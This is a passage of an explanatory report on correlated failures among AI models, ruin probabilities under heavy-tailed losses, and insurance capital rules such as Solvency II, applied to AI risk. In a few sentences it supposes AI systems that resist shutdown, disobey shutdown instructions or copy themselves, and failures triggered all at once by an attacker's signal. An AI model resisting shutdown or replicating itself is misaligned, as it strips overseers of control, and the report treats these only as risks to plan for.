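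Ross and colleagues likewise found that more capable models behaved more alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how correlated their decisions were after accounting for the gap between price and true value. Having the same provider did not significantly predict correlation, but seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, so this is weak evidence that the provider doesn't matter. Still, the result fits Kim and colleagues' finding and suggests that diversification may protect less as models improve.

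Other measurements differ sharply. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of just 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But forecasting errors are a poor test of shared flaws. Two forecasters who gave every event its true probability would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss by the same amount on each event.

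A deeper problem is that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together. If three systems each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, every pair looks independent. Yet all three might fail together a quarter of the time, or never. Rules that combine insurers' risks using a table of pairwise correlations have the same problem.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the joint failures directly. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2 percent. Chen explains the excess with a mixture model in which some problems defeat every model at once. Adding models then reduces the chance that all of them fail, but never below the share of such problems.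 (A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, and 17 problems is a small number.)

Joint failure also depended on the test's format. Chen found no question that every model missed on a multiple-choice science test, probably because with so many models at least one tends to pick the right option. But after removing the options from 79 of the questions, Chen found ten that every model missed. Real deployments don't come with a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may make joint failure look rarer than it is.

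Software engineers saw something similar long before language models. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus that also found substantial common failures, this time among 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote using 23 models.

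These experiments all measure wrong answers, bad trades or faulty code, not catastrophic failures. Models may miss the same mathematics problem because it's hard, which tells us little about whether they would all help a terrorist or disobey an instruction to shut down. The results are good evidence against assuming that failures are independent, but they don't justify using 60 percent or 0.12 as the correlation between catastrophes in a risk budget.

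Agreement among models can also help when the information they share is right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market and found that prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced random traders. The effect reversed when every model read the same false commentary, which claimed that the stock's estimated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was then five to seven times the baseline. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that using one algorithm for all decisions of the same kind is less of a problem than critics suppose. But its arguments mainly concern fairness and the quality of decisions, and don't establish whether a common model makes large disasters more likely.

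### Making joint failures rarer and smaller

Trout and colleagues say that many application developers keep a backup with another provider ready to take over. This works well in an outage, which is easy to notice, but badly when a model keeps running and makes harmful decisions without obvious signs of failure, because nothing prompts the switch. The backup may also have the same weakness, or fail under the load if everyone switches to it at once. Trout and colleagues propose standard systems for spreading this traffic among providers, and Zurich advises companies to test whether they can switch away from the AI or override it during a disruption.

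Using several models from one provider can also help. Trout and colleagues expect different model families to fail in different ways, and the handoff experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues gives this some support. But using several models offers no protection if an attacker breaks into the provider.

Fast patching limits how long a flaw can do damage. In the shared-flaw example, a flawed model causes about two failures a week across the 1,000 deployments. If operators recognise the first failure as a sign of a shared flaw and the provider fixes it within two weeks, about five deployments fail instead of 100. Trout and colleagues think this benefit is underappreciated, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months anyway. Patching is far less useful if all the failures come at once, as they might after an attacker's signal. It's also slower for downloaded models, since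 each operator has to install the fix.

A patch can itself be a common cause of failure. The global IT outage of 2024, which did not involve AI, began with a faulty update to security software and disabled about 8.5 million devices. Developers can reduce this danger by sending each new version to a few users first, but they have to wait long enough for a flaw to show before releasing it to everyone. If 50 of the 1,000 deployments tried a flawed model for a month, the developer would have only about a 36 percent chance of seeing even one failure. After six months the chance would be 93 percent, but by then the developer may well have released another model.

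For failures that spread too quickly to patch, Trout and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that would slow down or isolate whole groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. They also suggest firewalls to stop malicious instructions from passing between companies' agents. They say such protections get very little funding because everyone would benefit from them and no single company has enough reason to pay.

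## How large a reserve survives a long run of losses?

Patches and circuit breakers won't stop every failure. When a failure does damage that money can repair, someone needs enough money to pay for it and still have enough for the next one. Actuaries study this problem with the Cramér–Lundberg model, which Filip Lundberg introduced in his 1903 doctoral thesis and Harald Cramér developed from the 1930s on. The model gives the *ruin probability*, the chance that an insurer's reserve ever falls below zero.

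### The Cramér–Lundberg model

The insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a steady rate of c per year. Claims arrive at random times, on average λ of them a year. Their sizes are independent of one another and follow the same distribution, with mean μ. After t years the reserve is

U(t) = u + ct − (the sum of all claims so far)

So the reserve rises in a straight line between claims and drops at each one, which means ruin can happen only when a claim occurs.

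Claims cost λμ a year on average. An insurer that charges exactly λμ will eventually be ruined however much it starts with, because its accumulated random gains and losses swing more widely over time and nothing pulls the reserve upward. The insurer therefore adds a *safety loading* θ, expressed as a share of the average cost, and charges c = (1 + θ)λμ. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* explains that a positive loading keeps the ruin probability below 1. The firms in the earlier insurance example each paid $130,000 to cover an average loss of $100,000, a loading of 30 percent.

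Extra reserve lowers the ruin probability at a speed that depends on the *adjustment coefficient* R. *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) defines it as the positive number that solves

∫₀^∞ P(X > x) e^(Rx) dx = c/λ

where X is the size of a claim. If R were zero, the left side would be the mean claim μ, which is less than c/λ. Raising R gives more and more weight to large claims until the two sides match. A higher loading makes R larger, and a greater chance of big claims makes it smaller. Lundberg's bound is then

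ruin probability ≤ e^(−Ru)

R is the value that keeps the average of e^(−R × reserve) constant over time. With a starting reserve of u, that average is e^(−Ru). If the insurer is ruined, the reserve is negative and e^(−R × reserve) is above 1, so a chance of ruin greater than e^(−Ru) would raise the average. The chance of ruin therefore can't exceed e^(−Ru). *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wienner process perturbation* (2021) uses the same property in a version of the model where the reserve also fluctuates at random between claims. These fluctuations make R smaller, so the insurer needs a larger reserve.

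Now suppose that claims follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that P(X > x) = e^(−x) and the reserve is measured in mean claims. With a 20 percent loading, c/λ is 1.2. The equation for R becomes 1/(1 − R) = 1.2, which gives R = 1/6. For exponential claims there is also an exact formula:

ruin probability = (1/1.2) × e^(−u/6)

To get the ruin probability down to 0.5 percent, the insurer needs a reserve of u = 6 × ln(0.8333/0.005), or about 31 mean claims. Lundberg's bound gives 32. If the average claim is $10 million, a reserve of $310 million is enough to survive forever with 99.5 percent probability. The 1-in-200 standard that insurance regulators use covers only one year. If the loading were 10 percent instead of 20, the insurer would need 57 mean claims.

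The answer does not depend on the claim rate λ. Doubling the number of identical policies doubles both claims and premiums, so everything happens in half the time and the insurer's chance of ever being ruined stays the same.

### When a single claim can cause ruin

An exponential claim at least 31 times the average occurs about once in 30 trillion claims, so when an insurer with a reserve of that size fails, the cause is almost always an accumulation of claims rather than a single one. Extreme losses are far more likely when the distribution has a heavy tail. The standard example is a *power law*, in which P(X > x) is roughly proportional to x^(−α) for large x. The exponent α is called the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Raising the threshold x tenfold makes losses above it about 100 times rarer if the index is 2, but only about three times rarer if it is 0.5. The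 variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if α is 1 or less.

Lundberg's bound doesn't apply to such claims. As *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) points out, heavy-tailed claims have no exponential moments. The factor e^(Rx) grows faster than any power law shrinks, so the integral that defines R is infinite for every positive R. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the approximation that actuaries use instead when the reserve is large:

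ruin probability ≈ λ/(c − λμ) × ∫ᵤ^∞ P(X > x) dx

The formula above is roughly the sum, over all k, of the chance that the kth claim alone is larger than the reserve when it arrives. With a mean claim of 1 and a 20 percent loading, the reserve grows by 0.2 per claim on average, so it is about u + 0.2k when the kth claim arrives. Ordinary claims hardly affect the result except through their average.

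Take Pareto claims (the standard power-law distribution) with P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x)². Their mean is 1, as before, and their tail index is 2. The formula gives a ruin probability of about 5/(1 + u), so a 0.5 percent chance of ruin now requires a reserve of about 1,000 mean claims instead of 31. (The approximation is slightly too optimistic here, and the exact figure is several percent higher.)

| In units of the mean claim, with a 20% loading | Exponential claims | Pareto claims |
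|---|---|---|
| Reserve for a 0.5% ruin probability | 31 | About 1,000 |
| Reserve for a 0.05% ruin probability | 45 | About 10,000 |
| Chance that a given claim exceeds the 0.5% reserve | 1 in 30 trillion | 1 in a million |
| Typical shortfall if that reserve runs out | 0.7 | About 1,000 |
| Typical size of the largest of 100 claims | 5 | 11 |

The last row is worrying for anyone who has to choose between the two columns from experience. After 100 claims, the largest the Pareto insurer has seen is probably no more than 11 times the average, but it needs a reserve of 1,000.

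The required reserve depends on more than the mean and the tail index. A Pareto distribution that starts at 0.5 instead of zero can have the same mean and the same tail index of 2, but it requires a reserve of about 250, which is still eight times the exponential figure.

Heavy tails also make the shortfall at ruin larger. When an insurer with exponential claims fails, its shortfall is typically less than one average claim, so its customers get nearly everything they are owed. *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (2026) uses the fact that, with heavy tails, the shortfall becomes almost certain to exceed any fixed amount as the starting reserve grows. In the Pareto example, half of all ruins leave a debt at least as large as the original reserve.

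The calculations so far assume that the insurer knows its claim rate. *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* also covers an uncertain rate, by averaging the formula over the possible rates. If the true rate is equally likely to be 10 percent above or below the insurer's estimate, the Pareto reserve rises from about 1,000 to 1,400, and the exponential one from 31 to 54. If there is a 1 percent chance that the rate is at least 20 percent higher than estimated, no reserve can bring the ruin probability below 1 percent, because premiums would then never catch up with claims. For a new technology, underestimating the claim rate this way seems more likely than bad luck.

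### When sharing losses makes ruin more likely

Sharing a loss, the usual remedy when it is too large to bear, can raise a firm's chance of running out of money. Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved this in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) for a class of losses that includes every Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less, and therefore an infinite mean. They compared a firm that keeps its own loss with a firm that swaps it for shares in several independent losses of the same kind. The second firm makes smaller but more frequent payments. For these losses, the higher frequency outweighs the smaller size, so the second firm is more likely to run out of money whatever its reserve.

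The case of two firms and a tail index of exactly 1 can be worked out by hand. Measure losses in units of the smallest possible loss, so that P(X > x) = 1/x. A firm on its own with a reserve of x runs out of money with probability 1/x. If two such firms split their losses equally, the probability for each is

1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²)

The second term is positive for every x above 1, so splitting never helps. With a reserve of 100 units, splitting raises the chance of ruin only slightly, from 1 percent to 1.03 percent.

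The reserve needed to survive a long run of losses is much larger when the tail is heavier. If n firms with large reserves share everything equally, each firm's chance of ruin is multiplied by about n^(1−α), where α is the tail index and is lower for heavier tails. For 100 firms that would each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin alone, a tail index of 0.5 means that sharing raises the chance to about 1 in 100, and all 100 firms fail at once if ruin occurs. With a tail index of 2, sharing lowers the chance, as insurers expect, to roughly 1 in 90,000.

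In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), Chen, Embrechts and Wang also studied how firms would trade such losses in a market. If every firm already carries one, no firm wants to share. At most, firms swap whole losses, which benefits nobody. They can still gain by passing losses to an outsider that has none of its own and tolerates risk better. For very large losses, the obvious candidate is a government.

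### Does it help that real losses are finite?

A theorem about infinite means can still be relevant to real losses, even though their means are finite because no firm can lose more money than exists. Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that these models often fit the data better than the alternatives. An analyst can always cut off the tail at some maximum, but the results may then depend on the maximum chosen.

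A cap on claim size greatly reduces the reserve an insurer needs only if the cap is well below the reserve needed without it. For the Pareto insurer that needed about 1,000 times the mean claim, capping claims at 10,000 times the mean reduces the reserve by only about a tenth. A cap of 1,000 times the mean reduces it to around 550 mean claims, and a cap of 100 reduces it to around 150, which is still about five times the reserve for exponential claims. The world's finite wealth also caps losses, but at too high a level to help much. An insurer can set a policy limit low enough to help, but the limit caps only the insurer's share of the loss.

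Chen and colleagues show that sharing capped losses still makes a firm more likely to exhaust a given reserve if the caps are high enough. When n firms share equally, this is true of any reserve up to the cap divided by n. So if 100 firms equally share losses that can each reach $1 trillion, any firm with a reserve of $10 billion or less would be safer bearing its own losses.

The cap on each loss starts to help once there are enough insurers. Suppose that many insurers each carry one independent risk, which produces a loss with a tail index of 0.5, a minimum of $1 million and a cap of $10 billion. The average loss is about $200 million, and each insurer has $400 million to cover losses.

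| Insurers sharing equally | Chance that each one runs out of money |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 25 | About 25% |
| 100 | About 5% |
| 1,000 | Less than 1 in 50,000 |

In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden model a "nondiversification trap", in which insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or take part in reinsurance even though the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully. The trap can arise when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, which means they can't lose more than they own. A thousand insurers acting together could carry these risks with almost no danger, but two dozen would be five times worse off than if each had stayed on its own, so no insurer wants to be among the first to join. The paper suggests that a central agency might have to coordinate them.

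A central agency that pooled a thousand insurers couldn't make their risks independent. In the shared-flaw example, 1,000 deployments spread risk no better than ten independent ones would. If AI losses are also heavy-tailed, an insurer with thousands of customers could still be near the top of the table.

### How heavy are the tails of other disasters?

Nobody has measured a tail index for AI catastrophes, but there are estimates for other kinds of disaster. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers the cost of nuclear accidents. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) covers cyber incidents that hit several organisations at once. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers deaths in epidemics. The table also includes banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and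 failed systems, from an earlier analysis reported by Chen and colleagues.

| Disaster | Measure of size | Data | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Cost | 59 accidents above $20 million since 1980, out of 174 in all | About 0.55 |
| Cyber incidents | Organisations hit | More than 150 events, 2020–2024 | 0.74 |
| Epidemics | Deaths | 72 epidemics since 429 BC, 25 of them in the fitted tail | About 0.62 |
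| Banks' operational losses | Cost | More than 40,000 losses in eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |

Nearly all of these index estimates are below 1, where the mean is infinite and sharing risk increases it, but all of them are uncertain. Even with 40,000 losses, six of the eight banking lines had an estimated index below 1, but only two were significantly below it.

The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total cost of the 174 accidents behind the nuclear estimate. Wheatley and colleagues found that around 1980, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the median cost of accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, while the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. They think better safety measures may have suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones, although operators may also have begun to report more of the small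 ones. If AI followed the same course, a regulator would see ordinary incidents become milder even as the potential size of the worst one increased.

Researchers disagree about how old this pattern is. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) divided nuclear incidents from 1957 to 2011 into five periods of 25 incidents each and found the same power-law tail in every period. Wheatley and colleagues, using data on more accidents, found that costs before 1980 had a much lighter, exponential tail. The 2012 study also found that the industry's engineering analyses of what could go wrong implied losses with a finite mean and variance, while the incident record suggested that neither was finite.

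For nuclear power, the choice of a cap on losses makes a large difference. Wheatley and colleagues put the average yearly cost of accidents at about $1.5 billion if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and about $5.5 billion if the worst accident could be ten times as costly. They describe plants near New York and Zurich whose worst accidents could cost tens of trillions of dollars. So the average loss, which insurers start from when setting a premium, mostly reflects an assumption about the largest possible accident.

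In a more reassuring study of cyber risk, Henderson and colleagues used a language model to group insurance claims by common cause. This gave them many small events to analyze alongside the four that cost around $1 billion or more. With a tail index of 0.74, an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times rarer. By extrapolation, they expect an event 100 times as large as the largest in their data once every 206 years on average. They estimate that it would cost about $200 billion, which they consider massive but not crippling for the global insurance market.

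That figure is very uncertain. Refitting the curve to random resamples of the data gave estimated intervals with a standard deviation of 621 years. The data also measure victims, not dollars, and two other distributions fitted about as well as the power law. If the power law is right, each tenfold increase in event size adds nearly twice as much to the average loss as the one before, so events larger than $200 billion would account for most of the long-run cost. The return period for a single size of event therefore can't show that the total is affordable.

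Researchers disagree most sharply about the epidemic data. No disease can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb transform the data to respect that limit before fitting the tail. Their estimate of the true mean is then finite, at about 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with a historical average of 4.9 million. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed but has a finite mean, fits the same 72 epidemics as well as a power law does. The power law fitted well only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its estimated tail index kept rising as Corral raised the minimum size. Two standard errors either side of Cirillo and Taleb's own estimate give tail indices from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the mean could be finite even without a limit on deaths.

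Claiming that technological disasters have infinite-mean losses would therefore be rash, but planning as if they don't would be at least as rash. An insurer that wrongly assumes a very heavy tail holds too much money, but if it wrongly assumes a light tail, its losses may be more than double its reserve.

### What carries over to AI

Trout and colleagues see early signs that the tail of AI losses is thickening. Incidents per unit of use seem to be getting rarer, but the largest losses from a single incident are growing as people give AI more consequential work. They warn that if developers make little effort to control extreme risks, rare and severe events could account for most of the expected loss. At the extreme, one loss could far exceed everything else an insurer covers, and each new policy would then increase the insurer's exposure to catastrophe faster than its premium income.

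The tail of the loss distribution is harder to estimate. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies actuarial models to AI subscriptions, notes that there are no historical data on AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely extreme losses are to occur together. According to the paper, the only option is to use data from similar events, such as cloud outages, attacks through software suppliers and faulty model updates.

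Even good data on small incidents could mislead us about large ones. Wheatley and colleagues found that a power law described most releases of radiation well, but that the four largest, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, were far above the curve. They suspect that beyond some point an accident runs out of control and follows a different pattern. They had only 15 releases, so the evidence is thin. But an AI system that copies itself or resists shutdown would be a similar kind of runaway accident, and extrapolating from chatbots' everyday mistakes would probably miss it.

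The ruin calculations apply directly to AI losses that money can repair. A fund that AI companies paid into could cover a $5 billion software failure and then refill. Its managers should base its size on the largest loss it might have to pay, since the average loss is of little use for this, and they should expect to be wrong about the rate of failures.

None of this works for an unrecoverable loss. The Pareto insurer with a reserve of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of losing it all on the next claim. Its chance of ever being ruined is only about 0.5 percent, because premiums keep adding to the reserve. After 5,000 claims the reserve has typically doubled, and the chance that the next claim exceeds it has fallen by three-quarters.

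Now suppose that each deployment has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing human extinction. Collecting premiums does not make the next year of operation any safer. The number of policies dropped out of the insurer's formula, but here doubling the number of deployments doubles the hazard, with no extra income to offset it.

Premiums limit an insurer's total risk of ruin over a long run, but the total risk of extinction can be limited only if the hazard falls. To match the insurer's path to a total risk of 0.5 percent, developers with 10,000 deployments would have to make each one nine times safer by the end of the first year and 25 times safer by the end of the second.

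## How do regulators decide how much capital an insurer must hold?

Regulators mostly require an insurer's capital to last a year, rather than forever, as in the ruin calculations. The European Union's Solvency II law requires all but the smallest insurers to hold enough capital to survive the next 12 months with 99.5 percent probability, so only a loss that comes once in 200 years should use it all up.

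The law states this as a *value at risk*, the loss that an insurer has only a small, stated chance of exceeding over a stated period. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, gives the rule in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*. The capital requirement equals the value at risk at the 99.5 percent level over one year. The requirement covers existing policies and those the insurer expects to sell in the next 12 months. For existing policies, it covers only unexpected losses, as the $60 million of capital did in the earlier example of 1,000 insured firms.

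The rule applies to "all quantifiable risks", so a danger that nobody can put a number on adds nothing to the requirement.

### A limit that renews every year

Suppose an insurer starts every year with exactly the required capital and tops it up after any loss. If the years are independent, the chance that losses exceed its capital at least once in 40 years is

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%

Even if the years aren't independent, the union bound limits the insurer's chance of failing within 40 years to 20 percent. An insurer that meets the standard is almost certain to survive any single year, but still has almost a one-in-five chance of failing over a working lifetime. To keep the 40-year chance at 0.5 percent, it would need enough capital to survive all but 1 year in 8,000.

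*Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the law behind Solvency II, requires insurers to recalculate their capital requirement at least once a year. Each calculation leaves out the risk the insurer ran in earlier years. Solvency II therefore limits risk one year at a time, and a budget for cumulative risk would have to be stricter.

A yearly limit is reasonable for insurers. Each year, an insurer can raise its prices, find new investors or stop selling its riskiest policies. If it fails, another company can often take over its customers. Many insurers also hold far more capital than the minimum. Swiss insurers held 246 percent of the capital required under their country's own test in 2024, according to the Swiss Insurance Association.

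The standard also applies to one company at a time. If 200 insurers all hold exactly the required capital, the expected number of failures is one a year. Every company would meet the standard whether about one failed each year or all 200 failed together once in 200 years.

California's insurance commissioner has finalised a rule requiring insurers to assess how climate change, AI and cyberattacks could affect their finances over the coming decades, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). An earlier draft required projections for 2030, 2040 and 2050, according to Cueto's *California proposes long-term solvency regulation* (2025). This duty to plan and report is much weaker than a cap on an insurer's chance of failing at any time before 2050.

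### What happens in the worst years

Value at risk marks a level that losses should rarely exceed, but it doesn't measure how far beyond that level they could go. Switzerland instead sets required capital using *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years. In *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)*, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, explains that insurers model how their assets and liabilities could change over one year and compare their available capital with the required amount.

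The two measures can disagree about which of two insurers is more dangerous:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in 99% of years | None | None |
| Loss in 0.6% of years | $100 million | $80 million |
| Loss in 0.4% of years | $120 million | $1 billion |
| Value at risk (99.5%) | $100 million | $80 million |
| Expected shortfall (worst 1%) | $108 million | $448 million |

B needs less capital than A under value at risk but about four times as much under expected shortfall. If B's worst loss rose from $1 billion to $10 billion, its value at risk would stay at $80 million, while its expected shortfall would rise to about $4 billion.

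Setting capital by expected shortfall, the Swiss measure, reduces the harm to B's customers if B fails, but doesn't make B less likely to fail. B fails in the same 0.4 percent of years whether it holds $80 million or $448 million, but the larger amount reduces what it leaves unpaid from $920 million to $552 million.

For losses that follow a bell curve, the choice hardly matters, because value at risk is 2.58 standard deviations above the average and expected shortfall is 2.67. It matters for losses with heavy tails. If the tail index is 1 or less, expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst losses, is infinite unless the analyst assumes a maximum loss. Value at risk stays finite and is easier to estimate, because it doesn't depend on the size of losses that nobody has seen.

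Defenders of value at risk can also argue that capital is meant to make failure rare, and that governments and reinsurers have to deal with anything worse. This argument is fair when someone else can pay. Suppose a fund for AI accidents faces only one danger, a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a $1 trillion loss. Its value at risk is zero, and its expected shortfall is $10 billion, which would pay for 1 percent of the damage.

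### How the standard formula combines risks

An insurer can calculate its requirement with its own model, if its supervisor approves, or with a standard formula. The formula divides the insurer's risks into groups called modules, such as market losses and claims on property policies. Each module has its own 1-in-200 loss. Adding these losses together would usually overstate the total, because they are unlikely all to happen in the same year, so the formula combines them using a table of correlations:

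total = √(sum over all pairs i, j of correlation(i, j) × requirement(i) × requirement(j))

The sum includes each module paired with itself, at a correlation of 1. For two risks that each require 100, the sum is 100² + 100² + 2 × correlation × 100 × 100.

| Correlation | Capital for two risks of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 141 |
| 0.25 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 173 |
| 1 | 200 |

At a correlation of 1, the insurer gets no reduction in required capital for having two risks instead of one. An annex to the directive sets the actual correlations for the ten pairs of the five modules (market, default, life, health and non-life).

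| Correlation | Pairs of modules |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Default with non-life |
| 0.25 | The seven pairs not listed in the other rows |
| 0 | Life with non-life, and health with non-life |

"Default" is the risk that a company that owes the insurer money, such as a reinsurer, can't pay. Its correlation with non-life insurance (such as property and liability) is the highest in the table, presumably because a huge hurricane could bankrupt reinsurers just when an insurer needs them. An insurer with a requirement of 100 in each of the five modules would need 308 in total, 38 percent less than the sum of 500.

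The formula is correct for bell-shaped losses and a few related distributions. But CEIOPS (2010), the committee of European supervisors that preceded EIOPA, warned that many insurance risks have lopsided distributions, and that extreme losses often occur together even when ordinary ones don't.

The formula can give the wrong total even when risks are independent. CEIOPS gave an example of two independent risks, each capped by something like reinsurance, that each require 20 units of capital. With a correlation of zero, the formula gives a total of 28. The correct total is about 34, and to get it from the formula, the correlation has to be set to 0.445 even though the risks are unrelated. If the cap is 30 units instead of 20, the right parameter is negative. CEIOPS therefore advised choosing whatever parameters bring the total closest to the true 1-in-200 loss. The numbers in the table are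 best understood as adjustments that make the formula's total more accurate, so a measured correlation can't simply replace them.

The method can fail completely when it combines many small chances of failure. In the earlier shared-flaw example, 1,000 deployments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing this year. If each failure costs $1 million, each deployment's value at risk is zero, because its chance of failing is below 1 in 200. The formula therefore gives a total of zero at any correlation, even 1. The true value at risk is about $4 million if the failures are independent and about $100 million with the shared flaw.

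No supervisor would apply the formula to single deployments like this, but the example shows the danger of adding up values at risk, which can understate the loss by any amount. Adding up probabilities is safe because of the union bound.

### Where the loss figures come from

For natural disasters, insurers usually estimate the 1-in-200 loss with a catastrophe model. The modeller simulates, say, 10,000 possible versions of next year, each with its own random set of storms. For every storm, the model estimates the wind speed at each insured building, then the damage, then the amount the insurer would pay under each policy. Sorting the 10,000 yearly totals by size produces an *exceedance curve*, which gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed a given amount. If the 50 worst years all cost more than $400 million and the other 9,950 cost that much or less, the 1-in-200 loss is $400 million.

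Modellers often draw another curve for the largest single event in each year. An insurer needs both curves because three medium-sized hurricanes can cost as much as one enormous one, but a reinsurance contract that pays only for large events may cover just the enormous one.

The far end of the curve depends on very few simulated years, just ten for the 1-in-1,000 loss in this example. Simulating ten million years would make the curve smoother but wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about how often hurricanes strike. Real records are a weak check on that assumption because thirty years of them have only a 14 percent chance of including a year as bad as the 1-in-200 level. Modellers therefore rely heavily on physics and engineering. For AI catastrophes, nobody has a comparable set of realistic events to simulate.

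Lloyd's of London, a market where many separate groups called syndicates sell insurance, has a method that works with less data. Each syndicate must estimate and report what it would lose, before and after reinsurance, in each of a set of "realistic disaster scenarios". These have included a hurricane striking Miami, a bomb in Manhattan, two aircraft colliding over a city and a major cyberattack. Because the syndicates all consider the same events, Lloyd's can add up their estimates for each one and see whether too many of them have insured the same thing.

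Solvency II's standard formula uses scenarios too. For fire, an insurer finds the circle with a 200-metre radius in which it insures the most property, and assumes that everything inside burns down.

A scenario produces a loss without a probability, so it can't show on its own whether an insurer meets a 99.5 percent standard. Scenarios are good at revealing accumulation risk, though, because an insurer can work out which of its customers depend on a model provider without knowing how often that provider will fail. Scenarios only cover events that someone has thought of.

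### What happens when capital runs low

Solvency II sets two capital requirements, and a supervisor's duties depend on which one an insurer has breached. The upper is the 1-in-200 requirement. The lower is meant to mark the point below which customers would face an unacceptable risk if the insurer kept operating. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Minimum Capital Requirement* ties the lower requirement to an 85 percent chance of surviving the year, but keeps it between 25 and 45 percent of the upper one. An insurer with an upper requirement of €100 million has a lower requirement of €25 million to €45 million, unless a fixed minimum for small insurers is higher.

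The deadlines are in EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement* and EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Minimum Capital Requirement*.

| | Below the upper requirement | Below the lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer tells its supervisor | Immediately | Immediately |
| Insurer submits a plan | Within 2 months | Within 1 month |
| Insurer restores its capital or cuts its risk | Within 6 months, or 9 with an extension | Within 3 months |
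| Supervisor can freeze the insurer's assets | In exceptional circumstances, if its finances will get worse | Yes |

An insurer must also tell its supervisor if it might breach either requirement in the next three months. If the supervisor finds a breach that the insurer missed, the period for submitting a recovery plan starts on the date given in the supervisor's notice, according to EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on supervisory practices and expectations breach of SCR* (2021).

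The supervisor has little choice once an insurer's capital falls below the lower requirement. Under the rule in EIOPA's *Withdrawal of authorisation*, it must withdraw the insurer's licence if it judges the rescue plan clearly inadequate, or if the insurer doesn't carry out an approved plan within three months of noticing the breach.

These steps depend on an insurer's capital, which an accountant can measure before any customer has lost money. Similar steps for AI developers would need an equally measurable trigger.

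The deadlines are much looser when many insurers are in trouble at once. After a market crash, a long period of low interest rates or a major catastrophe, EIOPA can declare an exceptional situation. A supervisor may then give the affected insurers up to seven extra years to meet the upper requirement, as long as they report significant progress every three months. The extra time makes sense because prices would fall further if every insurer sold its investments at once to restore its capital. The same rule would be a bad way to handle a flaw in a widely used AI model, because acting becomes more urgent as more systems are affected.

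### Model error and the lessons of 2008

A 99.5 percent standard is only as reliable as the model used to apply it. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that an insurer's model has missed something important, and that the insurer's true chance of failing this year would then be 20 percent. Its overall chance of failing is about 0.9 percent, nearly double the official 0.5 percent. If it raised enough capital to meet a 1-in-2,000 standard under the same model, but that capital didn't protect it against the error, its chance of failing would still be around 0.45 percent. Once the chance that the model is wrong exceeds the target chance of failure, making the model's calculations more precise is mostly wasted effort.

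Supervisors supplement the capital calculation with other checks. They review insurers' models, can demand extra capital when a model seems inadequate, and require every insurer to make its own wider assessment of its risks. These checks help with errors that somebody suspects, but much less with a danger that both the insurer and its supervisor have overlooked.

The 2008 financial crisis is the standard example. CEIOPS noted that property prices, share prices and the interest premiums on risky loans had not been strongly correlated in good times, but then all worsened sharply together, each aggravating the others. An insurer that had estimated the correlations from the good years would have held too little capital.

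The American insurer AIG needed a government rescue in September 2008. Much of the trouble came from a subsidiary that had guaranteed mortgage securities and couldn't meet demands for cash when their value fell. State insurance regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies but not that subsidiary, so stricter capital rules for ordinary policies wouldn't have prevented the subsidiary's losses. A limit on total risk from AI would similarly fail if it didn't cover the most dangerous activity.

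Solvency II took effect in 2016, so the 2008 financial crisis didn't test it, but CEIOPS used the crisis to argue for basing correlations on extreme losses. International banking regulators went further and replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in their standard for trading losses. Neither change solves the problem of estimating how risks will behave in a crisis unlike any before.

### The revised rules from 2027

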